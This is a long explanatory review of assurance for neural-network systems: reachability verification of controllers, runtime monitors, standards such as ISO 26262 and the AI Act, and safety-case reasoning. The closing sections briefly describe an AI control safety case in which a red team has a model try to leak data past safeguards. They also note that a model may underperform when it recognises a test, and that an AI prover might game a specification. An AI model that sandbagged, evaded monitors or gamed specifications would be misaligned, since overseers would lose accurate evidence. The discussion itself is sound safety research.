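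The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as all distances from 80 to 100 metres and all speeds from 30 to 31 metres per second. It bounds the commands the network could give in any of those states, then uses the equations of motion to bound the states the system could reach by the next command. The result becomes the starting set for the next step. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region before the time limit, the property holds.

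Small errors can grow quickly in this process. Take a controller that moves a quantity x towards zero by subtracting half of it at each step:

x′ = x − 0.5x

If x starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and within 0.001 of zero after ten. But plain intervals lose the link between x and the correction. Since x lies between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, the computed range after one step is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps it is about −58 to 58, so the verifier can't distinguish this working controller from one that is out of control.

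Better tools limit this growth with the same remedies that verifiers use on single networks, tighter bounds and splitting into cases.

Researchers compare these tools every year in the ARCH competition. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes results for five tools on 12 problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four of those tools on the same problems. The outcomes were essentially unchanged, although one tool, JuliaReach, had become much faster. The table shows some of the 2026 results.

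| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Drone reaching and holding a height | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Not settled |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not settled |
| Same task, training for robustness | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Not settled | No result | Not settled |

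The cruise-control problem is the closest to automatic braking. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the network must keep a safe distance for five seconds, during which it issues 50 commands. All four tools proved that it keeps that distance. Like other proofs about controllers, these leave out the sensors.

The way a controller is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. One of the two robot controllers was trained in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states at once, and CORA verified the second about 180 times faster. A company that intends to verify a controller should therefore plan for verification before training.

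The docking problem has gone unsolved for another year because the spacecraft's speed limit is a curved function of its distance from the target. JuliaReach succeeded only on a version with half the range of starting speeds. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is also difficult because the controller acts 50 times a second. CORA proved that controller correct only for a starting set with 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, or less than 3% of the original volume. All the controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons.

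One problem tests whether following the advice of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks keeps aircraft apart, a question that work on the networks had left open. One aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending, 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. For the next ten seconds, the networks' advice must keep the height difference above 100 feet. The tools could not efficiently cover every possible pilot response, so they used two simple assumptions about how hard the pilot responds. They proved that the advice meets this requirement under both assumptions at a descent of 19.5 feet per second, but found violations under both at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second.

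The violations at the two higher speeds were due to a fault in the specification, because no advice could have met its requirement. The hardest climb in the model is an upward acceleration of a third of gravity. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other, descending toward it at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately pulls up that hard is still less than 100 feet above it two seconds later. The aircraft would also still have had 23 seconds before losing their horizontal separation.

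In 2026, three tools proved that the controller in the competition's pendulum problem meets its specification, but the fourth, immrax, found a violation. A real controller reads the state at intervals and holds its command until the next reading, whereas immrax models one that reacts continuously. The two answers can both be right because they concern different systems, and better algorithms can't remove this kind of contradiction. On a spacecraft-attitude problem, Sasaki and colleagues record a violation for immrax in their table but a proof in their text.

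### Runtime monitors

Engineers can add a runtime monitor that switches control from a network to a simpler fallback when something looks wrong, instead of proving that the network always behaves well. They then need less evidence about the network but must show that the monitor and the fallback work.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. If the brakes take T seconds to respond and then slow the car at a rate a, the distance it needs to stop is

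D = vT + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with T = 0.3 seconds and a = 8 metres per second squared, D is 6 + 25 = 31 metres. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds has to act earlier, because the network might accelerate the car until the next check. If the car could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the monitor must start braking when the gap is 34 metres. The car then stops in time whatever the network does, and the argument doesn't depend on the network's size.

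The guarantee now depends on the measured distance, the monitor's timing and the brakes' strength. On a wet road where the car slows at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres to stop, and a monitor set for dry roads would act too late. The fallback also has to be safe when it takes over. For example, braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there could cause a rear-end collision.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains why Collins uses this approach for aircraft. The company ran Marabou on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The aircraft always turned away when another aircraft was less than 2,750 metres away and flying in the same direction, as intended, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. In a separate demonstration, a neural planner and a conventional backup planner each produced a route, and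 a third component predicted both aircraft's paths and selected one of the routes. Collins tested this arrangement with both a working network and a deliberately defective one.

The arrangement is harder to apply to a camera. The monitor in the stopping example needs information about obstacles, and if that information comes from the same camera network, the monitor will miss any pedestrian the network misses. Radar can provide a separate measurement, but it may not distinguish a person from a harmless object.

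SMIRK has a different kind of monitor, called a safety cage. It uses a second neural network trained to compress and redraw images like those in the training data. If the redrawn image differs too much from the original, the system treats the input as unfamiliar and does not brake. This reduces unnecessary braking, and the driver can still act. But a real pedestrian in unusual clothing might also look unfamiliar, and then the monitor would cancel a correct detection.

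Engineers have to measure how often such a monitor makes errors. If the detector is wrong on one image in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of those errors, an error still gets through on one image in 10,000. Engineers have to measure that 90% on images the detector gets wrong, because a monitor can reliably reject strange images and still miss the ordinary-looking ones that fool the detector. False alarms matter too. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one good image in 1,000 does so 36 times an hour.

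### What the main texts require of a braking network

Several standards could apply to a network that detects pedestrians for automatic braking. ISO 26262 deals with harm caused by faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may have no fault in this sense, since it runs as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour in a system without faults, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ideas from both standards to AI. UL 4600 is for products that operate without human supervision, so it would apply if the network were used in a driverless car.

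The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. EASA's guidance and the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 cover only aviation, but they show what a carmaker would face under aviation's rules. The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of "high-risk" systems, and its Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it would require for the braking network | Methods and numbers |
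|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Control of hardware and software faults, with more effort for greater risks | Recommends methods by risk level; sets failure rates for hardware only |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | A search for situations in which the fault-free system is dangerous | Developer sets the acceptance criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024, as a specification short of a full standard | AI safety requirements, suitable data, verification and a supporting argument | Offers methods; sets no miss rate |
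| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A safety case and independent assessment, if the car drives itself | Developer chooses both |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 1 published 2021, Part 2 published 2023 | Evidence of robustness, if the developer adopts the series | Part 2 covers formal methods; sets no distance ε |
| EASA guidance | New issue June 2026; first binding rules still a proposal | In aviation, evidence on data, generalisation, stability and robustness | Sets objectives and leaves the means open |
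| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, still in development in mid-2026 | In aviation, similar evidence for both the trained and the installed network | Sets a process and allows several methods |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law since 2024, with application postponed | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, through future vehicle rules | Neither |

ISO 26262 settles little about how reliable a neural network must be. At the highest risk level, random hardware failures that violate a safety goal must occur less than once in 100 million hours, but the standard sets no equivalent limit on how often a network may miss a pedestrian. For software, it grades methods by how strongly it recommends them, and even at the highest risk level it grades formal verification as "recommended" rather than "highly recommended".

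The aviation process is more specific about learned components. In an early version of the joint standard outlined by Cofer, developers train the model on data that represent its operating conditions, look for unintended behaviour, turn the model into ordinary software, and show that the installed version keeps the properties of the trained one. The last step addresses differences between the idealised network and the program that runs.

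Unintended behaviour has three parts in this outline. Generalisation concerns new inputs between the training examples, stability concerns small changes around those examples, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operating conditions. (Most researchers would call the second of these local robustness, so two teams can claim "robustness" and mean different things.)

Cofer suggests starting where either the danger or the complexity is low. If failure would have only minor effects, ordinary testing with little examination of the network's internals may be enough. Even the most critical functions could use a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs, provided that proofs, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data rule out unintended behaviour. A braking controller that reads distance and speed might qualify, but the camera network would not, because Cofer judged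 that complex networks could not yet meet these objectives.

### Delays to the rules

Both aviation texts lag behind the technology they cover. The committee writing ED-324/ARP6983 began work in 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that summer. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies developing the standard, aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that month, still lists it as under development. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for June 2027.

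EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* in September that the public comment period had closed in March and the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA widened its guidance to include reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

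The AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

One reason was the lack of harmonised standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act, which matters a great deal because the Act itself requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and later aimed for the end of 2026. Their draft framework refers to the ISO/IEC 24029 series for robustness, so this voluntary series may become the normal way to comply.

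Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those industries. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to this part of the Act. For a braking network, the new dates therefore matter less than when and how the vehicle rules change.

### Uniform or flexible rules

None of the eight texts specifies how many pedestrians the camera network may miss or how many images a carmaker should test it on. Levy and Perl consider this the central weakness of AI regulation. They contrast it with aviation, where authorities set a tolerable failure probability for each critical function and developers follow a common software standard, DO-178. They say no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178.

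That record strongly supports checking software against its requirements in a uniform way, but it is weaker evidence that the requirements are right. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software followed its specification, which allowed it to push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. For a neural network that processes camera images, getting the requirements right is the hardest part, so a uniform procedure for checking the network against them would leave the largest problem unsolved.

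A uniform method can also become useless when the technology changes. For example, aviation's software rules require code coverage, which Cofer says means little for a neural network. Verifiers are also changing quickly, so a standard that prescribed the best tool of 2017 would already be obsolete. Carmakers may also design for a fixed test, as Kidd and Spivey suspect they do with standard pedestrian dummies.

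EASA has chosen flexibility for this reason. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, quotes the agency's aim of a "flexible and solid foundation for future adaptation as technology evolves", with room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. Paul, Prince and colleagues, in work for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tried an even less prescriptive approach, based on "Overarching Properties", on a system that helps aircraft align with a runway. This approach requires developers to show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system implements it, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm.

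The drawback is that developers may not know when they have done enough. NASA (2024) lists the kinds of evidence needed for learned components in aircraft but does not specify how much of each is enough. Under ISO 21448, one company could allow its detector to miss 7% of pedestrians and another 3%, and each could argue that it had complied. An assessor would have to judge each argument separately, and another assessor might reach a different verdict.

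It would be better to standardize the results companies must achieve and report, and leave the method open. Regulators could define what counts as a missed pedestrian, set the highest acceptable miss rate for given distances and light levels, and require every company to report its rate, the number of independent encounters and the software version. Companies could then choose between proofs, sampling and monitors, and everyone could compare the results.

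Regulators would have to choose limits that companies can show they meet. A large carmaker could collect enough independent encounters to support a limit of one failure in 10,000, but not one in a billion.

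## Combining evidence into confidence that a system is safe

An engineer may have a proof about a car's braking controller, test results for its camera network and a year of crash records, and still not know whether the car is safe enough to sell. Each piece of evidence supports a different claim, so someone has to argue from those claims to a conclusion about the car. A safety case is a written version of that argument, which other people can challenge.

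### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case makes a company explain why its own system is safe, rather than relying on detailed rules. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*. Britain later extended it to offshore platforms, railways and defence. Graydon and Holloway (2016) report in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that a British committee found in the 1970s that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking, and that many rules were out of date soon after they took effect.

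The case starts with a main claim, for example that a car brakes safely enough for pedestrians on rural roads. Its writers divide this into smaller claims: the detector finds pedestrians in time, the controller responds correctly, and the brakes work. They keep dividing until they can support each claim with evidence, such as a proof about the controller or a test of the detector.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates a measurement from the claim it is used to support. For example, engineers might find that a detector missed 5% of pedestrians in the test images, but the useful claim is that it will miss at most 7% of pedestrians on rural roads. That claim follows from the measurement only if the test images resemble rural roads, so the writers of the safety argument must state that condition and defend it separately.

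A defeater is a reason why a step might fail. For this step, one defeater is that no test image shows a pedestrian in reflective clothing. In their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask teams to record each defeater and how they dealt with it, and to base their confidence partly on how many serious ones they have eliminated. Their goal is "indefeasible confidence" (*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024), which means that no credible new information would change the verdict.

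That standard is hard to meet for a learned system. Before October 2023, a reviewer of Cruise's driverless taxis could have checked every recorded defeater and still missed a critical one, a pedestrian trapped under the car after a collision, if nobody had thought to record it.

### How doubt limits a claim

In the early 1990s, British experts had to judge the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was that it fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Some people then reasoned that because they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could treat one in 1,000 as certain.

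Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when this reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert is confident that a system's failure probability is at most y, but has a doubt of x that this is true. In the worst case, the system fails with probability exactly y if the expert is right, and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next use is then

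(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

If an expert is 99% confident in a claim of one failure per 10,000 uses, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, which gives 0.0101, or about one in 100. Almost all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so a claim of one failure in 10 million with the same doubt would still give about one in 100. To justify one in 1,000 at Sizewell B from belief alone, the experts would have needed to be 99.91% sure of a rate of one in 10,000.

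*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example with airliners. Suppose 90% of newly certified models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% turn out to have one every 100 flights. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, however careful the calculation behind the one-in-10-million figure was.

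The same limit applies to proofs. Suppose a verifier proves that a braking controller always brakes in time. The theorem rules out failures, so y is zero, but the engineers see a 2% chance that the specification is wrong, 0.5% that the verifier is wrong, 0.5% that the running software differs from the model, and 3% that the car will leave the assumed conditions. Their total doubt is at most 6%, which is also the worst-case chance of failure. A proof certificate that removed all doubt about the verifier would only reduce this to 5.5%, so the engineers would gain more from studying the roads where people will drive the car.

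This worst case is harsh because it assumes that the controller always fails if any of the doubts is justified. Strigini points out that engineers can often make a weaker backup claim that would hold even if the main one were wrong. If tests made the engineers certain that the controller fails at most once in 1,000 uses, whatever is wrong with the proof, the worst case would drop from one in 17 to one in 17,000. With only 95% confidence in that backup claim, the worst case would be about one in 330.

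### What a clean record adds

The effect of doubt shrinks surprisingly quickly as a system is used without failing. The table shows Bishop and colleagues' calculations of the worst-case chance of failure on the next use, for an expert who initially believes the failure probability is at most one in 2,000.

| Uses without failure | 90% sure | 99% sure | 99% sure, including a 50% belief that the system has no faults |
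|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 98 |
| 10 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 50 | 1 in 780 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

A single use without failure rules out a system that fails every time. After 50 such uses, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in 50 uses, which is often enough to matter but rare enough that it could have avoided failure so far by luck. The calculation assumes that the uses are typical of real service and that someone would have noticed any failure.

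In the first two columns, the figure never falls below one in 2,000, because the expert said nothing about lower failure rates. The last column has no such limit. An expert can reasonably believe that a short, formally verified program has no faults, but not that a camera network known to miss pedestrians has none.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The table is an example of conservative Bayesian inference. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, which is a judgement of how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it with data. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can justify in detail. In the conservative method, an engineer provides only one or two statements they can defend, and the result is calculated using the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

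*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to the driverless-car problem that Kalra and Paddock studied for RAND. Suppose a company is 90% sure before road testing that its car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The company wants to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

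In the least favourable case, the car either just meets the company's goal, with a death rate ε of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, or is only just worse than human drivers, whose rate p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The odds that it is good start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises them slightly, because such a mile is a little more likely with the good car. After n miles without a death,

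9 × e^(n(p − ε)) = 19

n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) = 0.747/(1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

A company that starts out 90% sure its car is safe needs 69 million miles of driving to become 95% sure, while RAND's method requires 275 million miles. RAND's 95% is a statistical confidence level, whereas the company's is a degree of belief. If the company had started only 10% sure, it would have needed 476 million miles, so the saving comes entirely from the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A company that is 90% sure only because it thinks highly of its engineers would calculate the same 69 million miles, but it would have much less reason to trust the result.

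The advantage also disappears after one death. The same theorem then requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under RAND's method. Zhao and colleagues let the good car be almost perfect, with as few as one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death is nearly impossible for such a car, so in the least favourable case the accident is very strong evidence that the car is not good.

The method can also carry evidence over to new software, which matters for companies that update their cars every few weeks. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If it is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the company's 90% belief that the goal was met applied only to the old version.

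Incomplete records can make even these cautious calculations too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that can fail either by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log records each failure but not its type, an assessor has to assume which type it was. Salako and Muhammad found that apparently cautious ways of using such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A carmaker should therefore record whether each error was a missed pedestrian or a false alarm, which is much easier to determine at the time than years later.

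### When two kinds of evidence share an error

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much a second kind of evidence could raise confidence. Suppose testing makes engineers 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

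If the engineers are only 90% sure that the methods are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. This is odd, since testing alone gave 95%, and the second method can hardly have made the program worse. Elsewhere in the report, they more sensibly give the confidence from the better method alone as the lower limit for methods that overlap. By that rule, the combined confidence is at least 95%.

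A small chance of a shared error can remove most of the benefit of combining evidence. Suppose a proof and a test campaign each leave a 5% doubt. If the doubts are independent, the combined doubt is 0.25%. But if 2 of the 5 percentage points come from the same possible mistake in the specification, the combined doubt is about 2.1%, more than eight times as much. Further proofs and tests based on that specification would not reduce the 2%, however many were added.

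Shared errors are easy to introduce. The same people may label the training and test images, so the test repeats their mistakes. A simulator and a test track may both use only pedestrians in dark clothing. Two networks trained on the same photographs may fail in the same fog, even if different companies built them. Evidence is more likely to be independent when it comes from different data, different physical principles and people who did not write the original requirements. For example, a carmaker can check a camera against radar and have outsiders choose the test scenes.

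### Whether to put a number on an argument

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety case from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve and found counterexamples to nine. Several of the methods can hide a serious weakness. For instance, if there is 99% confidence that each of 19 hazards is under control but only 10% for a twentieth, a simple average gives nearly 95%. With another method, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

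Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the methods works. Researchers had tried one on 31 master's students and asked 21 safety experts for their opinion of another. Most of the papers only showed that a method gave a plausible answer in one example. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

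Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should calculate confidence only after they have judged every claim true and dealt with the defeaters. The hazard with 10% confidence would then stop the process before anyone took an average. They add that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently. They also acknowledge that NASA's managers relied on unjustified numerical estimates before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

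This answers the counterexamples if reviewers recognise the weak claim. If they wrongly accept it, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for separate hazards, a weighted average, can still give high overall confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend them only for comparisons. That seems right, because a team can use the values to find out which extra test would raise its confidence most, but it shouldn't tell a regulator that its car is 99.5% certain to be safe. The paper also describes interviews with 19 practitioners, some of whom doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number.

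Bishop and colleagues' bound is less open to this criticism, because assessors can also use it to reject claims. Even without knowing whether the doubt is 1% or 3%, an assessor can see that a claim of one failure in a billion needs more support.

### Guaranteed safe AI

General-purpose AI is harder to cover in a safety case because people use one system for thousands of tasks, and its makers can't list all the conditions of use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious response, "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the mathematical model.

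For example, an AI might propose plans for running an electricity grid. The world model would describe how the grid responds to each change, the specification would limit the risk of a blackout, and the verifier would check every plan before anyone carried it out. One advantage is that the verifier can examine the plan instead of the billions of weights that produced it.

The obvious difficulty is the world model. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods, and that the worst dangers from AI are too complex to model adequately. Seshia, who co-wrote the proposal, had helped raise the same difficulty in 2016 for cars in rush-hour traffic. An electricity grid follows well-understood equations, but there is no comparable model of what happens when an AI persuades someone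 to do something or publishes instructions that a stranger later misuses.

Under the doubt bound, if experts have a 5% doubt that the world model includes every important danger, even a perfect proof cannot support a worst-case risk below one in 20 unless other safeguards would limit the harm. The proposal's supporters can answer that testing has the same problem and that testers usually leave their assumptions unstated, whereas a written model lets critics look for what is missing. The approach therefore seems most useful for narrow tasks in well-understood systems, where it would extend the kind of proof engineers already produce for small controllers.

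### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs, and the user doesn't have to trust the AI because a small, independent program checks each line and rejects any invalid step. This could remove much of the work of formal verification. In Brugger and colleagues' interviews, 19 of 29 participants said verification takes a lot of expertise, and 12 complained about having to maintain proofs when the code changes. An AI that can rewrite a proof overnight would help with both problems.

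AI may help most by verifying the ordinary software around a neural network. For example, an AI could prove that the code for resizing camera images is correct, or that a runtime monitor always triggers the brakes in time. It could also help engineers build verifiers that produce certificates, or prove that a fixed-point version of a network stays close to the original. In the example with a 6% doubt, this work could remove most of the 1% that concerned the verifier and the software.

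The other 5% concerned the specification and the conditions of use, which a proof checker doesn't examine. If an AI also writes the specification, it may add to the doubt about it. Asked to prove that a car always brakes for pedestrians, the AI might define "pedestrian" so narrowly that the theorem becomes easy to prove, and the checker would accept the proof. A person still has to read the specification and decide whether it covers what matters on the road.

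Most camera networks make mistakes, and AI can't prove a false claim that they don't. For true claims, it may find much shorter proofs than today's verifiers do, but some networks will probably remain too hard to verify because the underlying problem is NP-complete. Making proofs easier to produce should therefore help more with controllers and conventional code than with pedestrian detectors or chatbots, for which nobody yet knows how to state the theorem to be proved.

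### Safety cases for frontier models

AI companies and researchers have begun to write safety cases for the most capable models, mostly without proofs. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues consider an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak sensitive data. A red team tests the company's safeguards by making the model try to leak data past them. The safety case rests on three claims: that the red team got the model to try as effectively as it could, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the company extrapolated cautiously from the test to the real risk.

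Any of the three claims could be wrong. For example, if the model recognises that it is being tested, it may perform below its ability, and the first claim would be wrong. The case is still useful because a critic can see which claims to check. Another team can, for instance, try to get better attacks out of the same model.

Frontier safety cases can also depend on what a company does after release. Barrett and colleagues analyse one such claim, that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do so, the company would have to detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day and then complete the remaining steps in time. Every step has to succeed, so each one lowers confidence in the overall claim. With three steps and 95% confidence in each, overall confidence could be as low as 85%. If the steps are independent, multiplying the three figures gives nearly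 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that multiplication is correct for such a chain, although they advise against it for safety arguments in general.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against people's interests. The company judged the risk of a resulting catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. That wording is more honest than an unsupported figure such as one in a million, but two readers may understand "very low" differently, as officials did with "fair chance". Levy and Perl's complaint about regulation also applies, because no authority has said what level of risk would be acceptable.

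### Whether safety cases improve safety

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, said in a 2017 speech that contractors had written a large safety case in 2004–05 that declared the aircraft safe but "missed obvious risks". He blamed a culture of "paper safety", in which people wrote long, obscure documents that assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

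The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases, partly because people who set out to argue that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. In a review that the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published, Wilkinson objects that Leveson gave the Nimrod accident too much weight compared with research that found benefits. One accident doesn't show that safety cases do more harm than good, but Leveson and Wilkinson agree that there is no rigorous evidence on whether safety cases work.

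Habli and colleagues at the University of York, who are prominent in the field, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". It consists mainly of interviews and accounts of individual projects, in which many practitioners speak well of the method. A controlled comparison would be very expensive because a company would have to develop the same system twice. Also, few companies publish their safety cases. Even if a safety case does some good, the company might have prevented more accidents by spending the money on other safety work.

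One recommendation is to find out how safety cases might help before trying to measure how much they help. Writing the argument may help engineers understand their own system better. If so, a company that had an AI write its safety case could end up with a more complete document but lose the main benefit.
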